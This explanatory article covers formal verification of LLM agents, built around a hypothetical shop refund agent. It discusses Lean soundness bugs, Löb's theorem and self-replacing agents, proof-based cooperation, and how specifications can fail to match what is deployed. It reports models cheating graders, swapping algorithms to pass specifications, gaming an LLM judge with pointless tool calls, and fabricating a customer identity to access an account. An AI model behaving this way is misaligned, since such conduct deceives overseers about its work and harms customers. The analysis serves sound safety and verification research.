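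Even a small core can be wrong. *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) describes an error in Lean's core that let a malicious program obtain a proof of False. Patrick Hulin found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on July 22. A separate notice in the Lean Language Reference describes another error, which affected even the procedure the developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. An independent checker called nanoda had a different error instead, and a single false proof could exploit both.

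Errors outside the core can also mislead a user. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how Lean appeared to accept a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem because of a fault in a function that extracts part of a string.

People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to run into such errors. A language model that tries thousands of variants until the checker accepts one is more likely to find them, and some models already look for shortcuts. For 14% of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove in Vero, the grader had rejected the model's attempt for cheating. A team that relies on machine-written proofs should therefore run more than one checker. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares independent checkers on valid and faulty proofs.

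### Expressiveness and automation

With language models, choosing a more expressive logic now means giving up much less automation. A shop that wanted to prove B for any number of orders used to need an expert, or had to settle for checking a few orders with a model checker. A current model could probably write Lean proofs of B, C, E and F in minutes, including the stronger equation for E. De Moura expects models to choose strategies and lemmas, and decision procedures to keep proving the small claims because they do that faster and more reliably.

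But a proof that is easy to find helps only if someone has stated the right theorem. The local smoothing conjecture had a precise statement for decades before its proof, whereas a shop's requirements usually start as a policy in English. If the shop asks a model for a program with proofs of B, C, D and E, the model could deliver an agent that refuses every request. Something similar happens on benchmarks. *P³* (2026) notes that when a specification does not limit running time, agents sometimes satisfy it with programs that take exponential time. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler and slower one. In the five cases that Ye and colleagues identified, this let the agents prove all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original code.

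Models also tend to be better in languages they have seen more of. Yao included `grind` among the strategies he suggested to his agents because older training data contains few examples of it. Models have probably seen even less Golog, and without benchmarks nobody can measure how well they write it. Vero has almost no concurrent or temporal protocols, because existing formalizations of them did not fit into Lean projects of moderate size, so its results are weak evidence about progress properties such as D.

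A failed search is also much less informative than a model checker's counterexample. On the 62 hardest tasks in Yao's test, GPT-5.4 had solved 20 after twenty calls and 54 after fifty, so anyone who stopped at twenty would have had no proof for 34 tasks that the model later solved. When the buggy refund agent violated property C, the model checker produced the run "request, request, refund", whereas a Lean user who tried to prove C for the same agent would see only failed attempts.

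Proof assistants can partly make up for this. Isabelle's Nitpick searches for small counterexamples. An SMT solver that answers "sat" also returns values, although He and colleagues warn that these may be spurious if the query left out a definition. Vero also accepts a proof that a specification cannot be satisfied, which helped Ye and colleagues find errors in their benchmark. Such a disproof is as conclusive as a model checker's counterexample, but finding one requires a second search, and neither search is certain to end.

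## Agents that reason about agents using the same logic

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot take an action when its search for a proof fails. Rashie's design for financial agents, for example, allows a trade only if there is a Lean proof that the trade follows the rules. Similarly, a Golog agent's interpreter looks for actions that provably complete the program. The choice of logic therefore limits what such agents can do as well as what we can prove about them. This limit matters most when an agent has to judge another agent that uses the same logic.

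Suppose the shop lets its refund agent replace itself with new versions. Let Safe(v) mean that version v, and every later version that v leads to, never refunds more than an order's price. The agent installs v only if it finds a proof of Safe(v) in some theory T. An obvious candidate is a better-programmed agent that follows the same rule when it chooses its own successors. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is an obstacle to finding the proof needed to approve this candidate.

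### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the sentence in T's own language that means "T has a proof of φ". Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, list three conditions on □:

- If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

T must also allow self-reference. For every formula F(x), there has to be a sentence G such that T proves G ≡ F(G), where F(G) applies F to a code for G. Peano arithmetic, set theory, HOL and Lean all meet these requirements.

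Löb's theorem states that if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ. So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. To derive this, we assume ⊢ □φ → φ and take a sentence L for which T proves L ≡ (□L → φ).

1. ⊢ L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by the first two conditions.
3. ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second condition again.
4. ⊢ □L → □φ, because the third condition gives □L → □□L.
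5. ⊢ □L → φ, by the assumption.
6. ⊢ L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. ⊢ □L, by the first condition, and so ⊢ φ by line 5.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. This follows from Löb's theorem. The sentence "T is consistent" is ¬□False, which is equivalent to □False → False, so if T proved it, T would also prove False.

Bailitis and colleagues know of only one earlier machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, by Lawrence Paulson in Isabelle. *Löb's Theorem* (Bailitis, 2024) extended Paulson's work to Löb's result.

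### Why the agent cannot approve its equal

The refund agent now considers a successor that will install any version v for which it finds a proof of Safe(v) in T. A natural argument for approving the successor is that it installs only versions that T proves safe, and whatever T proves is true, so it installs only safe versions.

To use this argument, the agent needs ⊢ □Safe(v) → Safe(v) for every version v. Let "double" be a version that pays every refund twice, so that ⊢ ¬Safe(double). If T proved □Safe(double) → Safe(double), then by Löb's theorem it would also prove Safe(double), and T would be inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that every version it proves safe is safe, even if everything T proves is true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) described this difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle. The paper calls an agent "tiling"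 if it will approve the construction of agents very similar to itself.

The agent could still approve the successor by proving Safe(v) separately for each version v that the successor might install, but the agent would then have to do the successor's work in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses the Vingean Principle, named by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which requires a theory of trust between agents to allow for cases where one agent cannot predict what the other will do.

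A naive repair gives the first agent a stronger theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus an axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, since it has exactly the axioms it needs. The successor can approve only an agent that uses T₁, and that one can approve only an agent that uses T₀:

T₃ → T₂ → T₁ → T₀

After three replacements the list is used up. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, so it may reject an improvement that its predecessor would have accepted. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied such sequences and extended them past all the finite numbers. This gives the first agent more choice, but the theories still run out because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. For example, an agent that uses the union of all the Tₙ must choose some particular Tₙ for its successor,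 and only finitely many replacements can follow.

### Reflection in HOL

A principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" is called a reflection principle. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented one in the proof assistant HOL4. They distinguish outer HOL, in which the user works, from inner HOL, a deep embedding whose formulas and proofs are data. For a sentence φ such as Safe(v), their method has four steps:

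1. An earlier soundness theorem shows that every sentence provable in inner HOL is true in all models of inner HOL.
2. They assume that some type μ is large enough to serve as a universe of sets, and they use it to build one particular model.
3. Their software proves that the inner copy of φ is true in this model exactly if φ is true in outer HOL.
4. So if inner HOL proves the copy of φ, then φ holds.

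The drawback is that step 2 assumes the size of μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is uncountable and larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set, and any union of fewer than that many smaller sets is also smaller than it. HOL cannot prove that such a type exists, since it would then prove its own consistency.

A successor that reasons in inner HOL also cannot apply reflection to its own successor, because proofs in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms, not the assumption about μ. If inner HOL may assume n nested inaccessible cardinals, outer HOL needs n + 1, so the number of cardinals must fall with each successor, like the descent through theories described earlier.

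Fallenstein and Kumar get around it with a technique called model polymorphism, which replaces the fixed number n with a variable t. Let Large(t) mean that μ contains a chain of t nested inaccessible cardinals (counting μ itself), and let Safe(t,v) mean that v and its successors behave safely through t updates. Every version follows the same rule, which is to install v only with a proof in HOL of

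∀t (Large(t) → Safe(t,v))

From such a proof, their reflection principle gives a slightly weaker conclusion:

∀t (Large(t+1) → Safe(t,v))

Suppose someone has already verified how the initial version v₀ behaves before any update. To prove Safe(t+1,v₀), we may assume Large(t+1). Any version that v₀ installs comes with a proof of the required form, so by reflection it is safe for t updates. Counting the update that installed it, v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates. Reflection requires one extra cardinal, which matches the one update just used, so the next version can repeat the argument with the same rule and axioms.

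The theorem still assumes Large(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar justify this with a much stronger assumption from set theory, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which has infinitely many inaccessible cardinals below it. They left constructing an actual self-replacing system for later work.

Safety for every finite number of updates is enough for property B, because any overpayment happens after finitely many updates. It is not enough for property D, because an agent could respond to a request by installing a successor to handle it, the successor could do the same, and so on forever. The customer would never get an answer, even though no finite number of updates violates D.

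Some proof assistants restrict self-trust in other ways. In Nuprl, each use of a reflection rule has a level and may rely only on proofs from lower levels. Milawa lets a user replace its entire proof checker if the user supplies a proof that the old checker could already prove everything the new one accepts. This rule never requires a theory to prove its own soundness, but it also prevents any replacement from proving anything new.

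### Universes and the strength of Lean

In dependent type theory, universes play much the same role as inaccessible cardinals do in set theory. One can prove that a small language is consistent by defining its types and terms as data, then writing a function that interprets each type as a real type and each term as a value of that real type. A proof of False in the small language would become a value of the empty type, which has no values. *Löb's Theorem* (Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this method in Agda to check that several small languages are consistent.

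If the small language has universes, the interpretation needs a higher universe to contain them. Lean has one universe for every natural number, so in principle it can prove, for any particular n, that a version of itself with n universes is consistent. But it cannot prove this for all n in a single theorem. Any contradiction in Lean would use only finitely many universes, so such a theorem would prove Lean's own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The exact count of universes is hard to pin down. Carneiro and Buzzard (2024) discussed on the Lean forum how to cut Lean down to n universes, and Carneiro pointed out that the obvious way breaks the rule that every type has a type.

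Carneiro had earlier shown that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, remains consistent when we add the axiom "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for each natural number n. Bresolin and Mamino found, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, that set theory of this kind proves the same sentences of second-order arithmetic as Lean. Carneiro warns in *Lean4Lean* that his proof does not directly cover Lean 4, which added new features to the core. Lean4Lean is a proof checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check Lean's whole mathematical library. Carneiro has verified parts of the checker, and the work has uncovered one soundness bug in Lean's core.

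An agent that reasons in Lean therefore needs no new axiom to trust a successor that uses fewer universes. HOL has no universes, so the user has to add the assumption by hand. Neither system lets an agent approve a successor whose theory is as strong as the agent's own on the ground that the successor's proofs are always right.

### Logics that cannot describe their own proofs

Löb's theorem does not apply to propositional temporal logics such as LTL. An LTL formula cannot refer to another formula or to a proof, so LTL has no sentence □φ about its own proofs and no self-referential sentence L.

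The logic of knowledge has an axiom, Kφ → φ ("what the agent knows is true"), with the same form as the principle that T cannot prove. The axiom leads to no contradiction because Kφ is about possible worlds, and a propositional logic cannot form a sentence that refers to itself.

This does not make LTL a better choice for a self-replacing agent, because an agent that reasons only in LTL cannot state the claim "my successor installs only versions with a proof of safety". Someone working in a stronger logic has to state it and determine whether it is true.

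| Foundation | Can it describe its own proofs? | What an agent needs to trust every proof its successor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional temporal logics | No | An analyst who uses another logic |
| Situation calculus | Yes, as numbers, if the theory includes enough arithmetic | A stronger theory than the successor's |
| Higher-order logic | Yes, as a datatype | An assumption about inaccessible cardinals |
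| Dependent type theory | Yes, as a datatype | More universes than the successor uses |

### Two agents that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting, so standard game theory predicts that both defect.

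Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are programs that can read each other's code. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. Two programs that each simulate the other before choosing will run forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

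When two FairBots meet, there are proofs that both cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. If neither proof existed, both would defect, which would also be consistent with their code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1", and T be Peano arithmetic.

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, from the definitions of the two programs.
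2. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both programs find their proofs and cooperate, even if their code differs. The outcome depends on which proof each program looks for. If two programs instead cooperate by default and defect only if they can prove that the other defects, the same five lines, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect.

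FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so misses the extra point it would get by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second proof may use an extra axiom, "Peano arithmetic is consistent". PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because FairBot does so only if Peano arithmetic has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and an inconsistent theory would prove everything.

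An algorithm can work out what such programs do. It gives each sentence a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true at level n if φ is true at every level below n. The value that persists at high levels is the program's actual choice.

| Choice | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
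| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

These programs search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. It proves a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs, which implies that two FairBots cooperate if k is large enough. Critch reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and without hints they all got it wrong at first. The result also holds for programs with different code and different limits, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and each program's limit grows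 fast enough with the length of its opponent's code.

Gross and colleagues give a typed version in Agda. A player is a program that reads its own code and its opponent's and returns a type, which has a value exactly when the player cooperates. FairBot returns the type of proofs that its opponent cooperates with it. In this setting, □X → X is the type of an interpreter, which takes the code of a program of type X and runs it. If Löb's theorem holds in a language whose programs all terminate, it implies that the language cannot contain a general interpreter for itself.

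FairBot is still used as a formal example, for instance in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). But Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that rational agents will cooperate in practice. They call the setup artificial, mainly because each program gets a perfectly reliable copy of the other's code, and they add that the proof searches might take impossibly long. An LLM agent would also have to show that the code it hands over actually determines its behaviour.

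### Trust without a proof

Most real agents do not act on proofs. An LLM agent samples its next tool call, so Löb's theorem does not stop it from installing a new version of itself. The theorem only limits what we can guarantee about that version.

Even an agent that acts on proofs can often avoid the obstacle. If the shop keeps the payment tool and its check outside the software that the agent may replace, property F covers every successor, whatever logic the successor uses. The proof of F requires no reflection principle. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a similar design for an operating system. The system accepts only updates that leave the replacement mechanism unchanged or remove it. The obstacle returns when successors may rewrite the check, or when safety depends on judgments that no fixed check can make.

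Agents can also reason with probabilities instead of certainties. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcome by the agent's own estimates. One such agent chooses a complete policy in advance. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could get the same outcome by choosing the modified agent's behaviour directly. This agent does not satisfy the Vingean Principle, since it makes every decision in a single calculation. For an agent that decides one situation at a time, their simplest theorem assumes, roughly, that the agent already considers its own decisions good, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable.

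An agent that relies on probabilities also needs a way to assign them to mathematical claims it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises it over time. Each probability is the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The prices form a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the agent kept pricing claims of the form "this proved update is safe" at 50 cents and they kept turning out true, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying every one, so a logical inductor's prices have to rise.

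The algorithm also learns accurate beliefs about its own probabilities without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors come to trust their own reasoning strongly. This trust is close to what T could not provide, but it is weaker than a proof. If each replacement has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that a thousand replacements in a row are all safe is only about 37%. The criterion also concerns long-run profits and sets no date by which prices must be accurate, so a shop deciding today whether to install a new version has no bound on the error in today's price.

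## How a correct proof can fail to describe the deployed agent

A logical inductor can assign the wrong probability to the claim that an update is safe. A correct proof of property B or C guarantees that the property follows from the formal description. But people or language models wrote that description, and the shop can still lose money if the description doesn't match what happens.

### From a policy to a payment

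Suppose the shop's policy is "Never refund more than the customer paid, and get the customer's agreement to the amount first." The meaning can change in five places between this sentence and the bank transfer that makes the refund. In each case below, the formal proofs of B and C are correct.

The first possible error is in translating the policy into formulas. Property B limits refunds to price(o), but the policy limits them to what the customer paid. If a customer uses a 20-dollar voucher on a 50-dollar order, the policy allows a refund of at most 30 dollars, but B allows 50.

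Someone also has to choose which facts the state records. The refund agent's state has one refund total for each order number. If an item is out of stock, the shop's software might copy the order to a new number with the same price. A customer who paid once could then get 50 dollars back on each number. Neither total would exceed its order's price, and the state has no variable that links the two orders.

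Software also has to label real events with the model's events. The model contains confirm(o1,40), but the software receives a chat message. If a stranger opens a chat about someone else's order and types "yes, 40 is fine", the software may record confirm(o1,40). The refund then satisfies C even though the customer never confirmed anything.

The proofs also make assumptions about the environment, for example that a history never loses events. Suppose the customer confirmed a 40-dollar refund yesterday and the agent paid it this morning. The database fails at noon, and the staff restore last night's copy. The confirmation is still there but the refund is missing, so the check finds a total of 0 and permits the same payment again. People who test AI models can also make wrong assumptions about the environment. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had told models they were in a simulation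 when they were connected to real systems.

Finally, the agent may be able to do things that the formal model omits. If the LLM has a tool for editing orders, it might change the price of o1 from 50 to 500 dollars and then refund 400 dollars after the customer confirms. The payment passes the check because 400 ≤ 500. Prices never change in the formal model, so the proof of B does not cover this case.

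### Actions that are not single steps

Robotics had this problem before anyone built LLM agents. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) compares two robots that a Golog program represents the same way, since both can move between places, pick things up and put them down. One, a household robot, can reach far across a table but has to line up with it carefully. The other, a logistics robot, can move in any direction but has to drive close to a machine to use its gripper. Its camera takes time to start and can interfere with the machine's light barrier, so the camera should be on only when needed.

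Golog programs usually treat grasping an object as one action with a definite result. But the household robot has to calibrate its arm before using it, and because the arm swings around during calibration, the robot must do this before it drives up to a table. Designers usually leave such details to a lower layer of software, but that layer has no information about which actions come next, so it may start the calibration when the robot is already at the table. A proof about the Golog program cannot rule out the resulting collision, because the program has no action for calibrating the arm.

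Hofmann keeps the abstract program and adds a separate model of the robot, built from timed automata (automata with clocks). An algorithm constructs a controller that runs the program and obeys the timing rules whatever the environment does, for example by switching on the camera early enough. The problem is decidable, but this algorithm scales poorly. A second method makes simplifying assumptions that let existing tools for timed automata solve the problem.

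Both methods depend on correct figures for the hardware. Hofmann computes different controllers for a camera that starts in one second and one that needs five, so a controller built on the wrong figure may not be safe. A proof about the refund agent has a similar weakness, since the model treats refund(o1,40) as a single action, but the real refund may involve several messages to a bank and take days.

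### How often translations keep their meaning

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in verifying LLM agents. Their main evidence is the PDDL result mentioned earlier, in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a model reads an English description of a planning task and a file defining the possible actions, then writes the starting facts and the goal in PDDL. The tasks involve stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

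Two PDDL files can look different and still describe the same task. To compare them, Zuo and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adds every fact the goal implies and then looks for a one-to-one match between the objects in the two files. Although 94.4% of GPT-4o's files had a solution, only 24.8% described the right task. The 34.2% figure is for another model, Gemma 2 27B, after training on data from the benchmark. Each figure is a result for one model from 2024, so the two do not give a range for language models in general.

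The accuracy scores also combine serious errors with milder ones. The models often declared types for objects in domains that have no types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested gpt-4.1-mini on tasks from Planetarium and two other sets. Their system accepts a translation if it parses, uses the right vocabulary, has a plan that a separate program validates, and satisfies an LLM critic. Otherwise the model gets feedback and up to two more attempts. A shop could use all of these checks, because they don't require a correct answer for comparison. The researchers did have correct answers, so they could measure how much the checks missed:

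| Tasks | Example in the prompt | Passed all checks | Matched the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | None | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Planetarium | One | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, similar domains | None | 77.2% | 84.2% |
| AutoPlanBench, similar domains | One | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Tasks with durations or numbers | None | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Tasks with durations or numbers | One | 73.3% | 6.7% |

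Each row covers at most 60 tasks. For the last two rows, a match means the same structure apart from object names, so some mismatches may be harmless. These rows are still worrying for a refund agent, whose rules are mostly about amounts. On AutoPlanBench without an example, more translations matched than passed, because the checks also rejected some correct ones. When Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of the critic's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13. Of the 12 translations the critic had rejected, 8 were faithful to the English. Runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern.

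Results for LTL vary just as widely. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of its system's formulas were well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. On a different benchmark, *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that 78.6% of the formulas from a model with only 14 billion parameters were correct.

Translation accuracy is even harder to measure for formulas about what agents can guarantee. The names of facts and agents come from the English request, so two translations may use different names, leaving no common game on which to compare them. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore uses an LLM to judge whether the two translations mean the same thing.

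Repeated refinement can help a great deal. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) applies it to the harder task of writing the actions themselves. Compared with a single attempt, its system raised average scores on ten domains from 0.53 to 0.95 with DeepSeek-v4-flash and from 0.71 to 0.93 with GPT-5-mini, using two to three times as many tokens. But benchmarks come with reference answers, and a shop has none for its own refund policy, so even if 95% of its formulas are right, it doesn't know which ones are wrong.

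### What the verifier tax study measured

Dantas and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the other result mentioned earlier, that blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left few tasks both safe and correct. The result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Each model ran every task three times in each of three agent designs, for a total of 2,970 conversations. In the strictest design, the model that proposes a tool call also checks it against the policy in a separate step. After three rejections in a row, the software carries out the last proposal anyway, but this happened in only 28 conversations.

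In the following table, "safe success" means that the agent completed the task without breaking the policy.

| Model and task | Success, without → with policy verifier | Safe success, without → with policy verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

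Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not lower it in any of the four cases. The study therefore does not support one of Dantas and colleagues' principal findings, that enforcement reduces safe success. It does show that enforcement takes more computation, because the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues give both this finding and the translation figures their lowest certainty rating.

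The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the table. With the policy verifier, that model completed 21.5% of these tasks, and nearly all of those conversations contained a violation. If the verifier had stopped 94% of such violations, few would have got through in conversations of at most 15 turns. The verifier and the script that later audited the conversations probably counted different things as violations.

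Most of the violations the script found in retail were made-up identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this and gave the agent access to an account, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. A monitor that treats every successful lookup as proof of identity would label this customer as authenticated. The record would then satisfy the rule "no refund before authentication", although nobody had checked who the customer was.

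### Mismatches that a particular logic invites

All the failures so far can occur with any of the four foundations. Each foundation also makes certain mistakes especially easy.

In the situation calculus, the typical mistake is a successor state axiom that ignores a relevant action, as when the axiom for refunded left out chargebacks. The Lean definition of "total" has the same weakness, because its last case covers every event that is not a refund. But in Lean, the author can replace this catch-all with a separate case for each kind of event. If someone later adds chargebacks, Lean will reject the definition until it has a case for them.

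Propositional temporal logic reduces each event to labels that are true or false. The formula for C, G (refund → O confirm), was adequate when 40 dollars was the only possible amount. If the shop later allows other amounts but keeps the formula, a customer can confirm 10 dollars and receive 40, and the model checker will still report that the formula holds. First-order temporal logics can compare the amounts, but they also require the software to decide whether "OK, I suppose" counts as a confirmation.

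In higher-order logic, a type may contain objects that the author did not intend, like the function in CASLve that repeats an action any number of times. That function made a planned theorem false, which revealed the problem. An unexpected value that makes a theorem true is worse. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so an author who states B as price(o) − refunded(o) ≥ 0 can prove it for every program, even one that refunds 80 dollars on a 50-dollar order.

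Typed workflows make it easy to treat a postcondition as a fact. Lean4Agent's LLMExec axiom assumes the postcondition before the agent runs. In Lean4AgenticRL, Wang and colleagues call a workflow stage "verified" if its postcondition holds after the agent has run. As in Lean4Agent, an LLM judge evaluates the predicates that code cannot check. A refund workflow, for example, could have a stage called "get the customer's agreement". If the judge misreads the conversation and wrongly concludes that the customer agreed, the next stage starts as if they had.

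An agent can also learn to exploit the judge. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with and without a penalty for empty or repetitive tool calls. Without the penalty, the model learned to satisfy the judge with pointless actions, such as printing text or rerunning the same command. It issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. It solved 49.4% of SWE-Bench-Verified problems, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the penalty.

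### Reviewing the formulas

One remedy is to have someone other than the translator review each formula. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) points out that when a single model does the translation, nothing outside the model checks for the blind spots it acquired in training. But a reviewer such as a shop manager usually can't read temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests giving such reviewers a short explanation that links each part of the formula to part of the request, and a timeline that shows what the formula requires.

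*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates part of the review. Its system translates each formula back into English, and an LLM judge compares the result with the original request. If the two differ too much, the system withholds the formula. In one example, the judge gave a back-translation 40 out of 100 for its time limits, and the system withheld the formula.

Back-translation does not expose an ambiguity that survives in both directions. In English, C becomes "every refund comes after the customer has confirmed the amount", which a manager would probably approve. The manager might object only after seeing a run in which the customer confirms 20 dollars once and the agent pays 20 dollars twice. A model checker or SMT solver can generate such runs, so reviewers could check example runs that a formula allows as well as the formula itself.

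Even careful reviewers of example runs see only what the model can represent. No run of the modeled refund agent contains a voucher or a copied order number, so the examples would not remind a reviewer that these exist.

### Abstraction theorems

A proof can also connect an abstract description of the agent to a more detailed one. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) does this for pairs of basic action theories. A refinement mapping maps each abstract action to a ConGolog program of detailed actions, and each abstract fluent to a detailed formula. In the paper's shipping example, "deliver" becomes "unload, then get a signature", and a shipment counts as delivered if the agent has unloaded it and someone has signed for it.

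The abstract theory is a sound abstraction if every model of the detailed theory has a matching model of the abstract one. Two models match if they agree about all the abstract fluents at the start and continue to agree as the agent acts. Every possible abstract action must correspond to a complete run of its program, and every complete run to a possible abstract action. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, restate a theorem that reduces soundness to three conditions:

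1. The detailed description of the initial situation implies the abstract one.
2. After any sequence of completed programs, an abstract action's precondition is true exactly when its program can run to completion.
3. Whenever a program finishes, the fluents have changed as the abstract successor state axioms require.

For the refund agent, let refunded(o) stand for the total that the bank has paid on o. Let refund(o,x) stand for a program that sends a payment message to the bank and sends it again if no reply arrives. Suppose the bank makes the first payment but its reply is lost. The program sends the message again, the bank pays again, and the total rises by 80 dollars instead of the 40 that the abstract axiom requires. Condition 3 fails, so trying to prove it reveals an error that the proof of B could not. The shop can fix this by giving each refund a reference number and having the bank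 ignore repeats.

Condition 2 may also fail, because the program cannot finish when the bank's service is down, even if the customer has confirmed and the amount is within the price. The author then has to add "the bank is available" to the abstract precondition.

If all three conditions hold, B carries over to the detailed theory, so the bank's total is at most the price of the order after any sequence of completed programs. The theorem does not cover moments when a program is still running, or payment programs that overlap. It also depends on the detailed theory being accurate. If that theory omits lost replies, all three conditions may be provable while the real bank still pays twice.

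Someone also has to find a suitable abstraction, and the theorem gives no method for doing so. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance asked GPT-4o to write abstract versions of planning domains. It made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It made more errors when it had to combine several actions into one, and it handled actions better than the facts they change. Human experts and a plan validator checked the results, but nobody proved that the abstractions were sound.

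### Proofs about the code and checks while it runs

The program can differ from its model. To save time, a programmer might have the payment check add up only the refunds among the last 100 events, while the model adds up all refunds in the history. In a long conversation, an early refund drops out of the program's sum, and the agent can pay the customer too much. The proof that the model satisfies B is still valid, but an attempt to prove B for the code would fail.

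Some systems therefore run the same code they verify. VeriGuard, described by Dantas and colleagues, generates a policy as code, verifies it in advance and then uses it to monitor the agent. LeanGuard's theorem likewise covers the rule evaluator that decides on each call. This removes the gap between the model and the monitor's code, but the proofs still assume that the reported events happened. If a stranger's message is recorded in the history as confirm(o1,40), the verified code will process that record correctly and the payment will go through.

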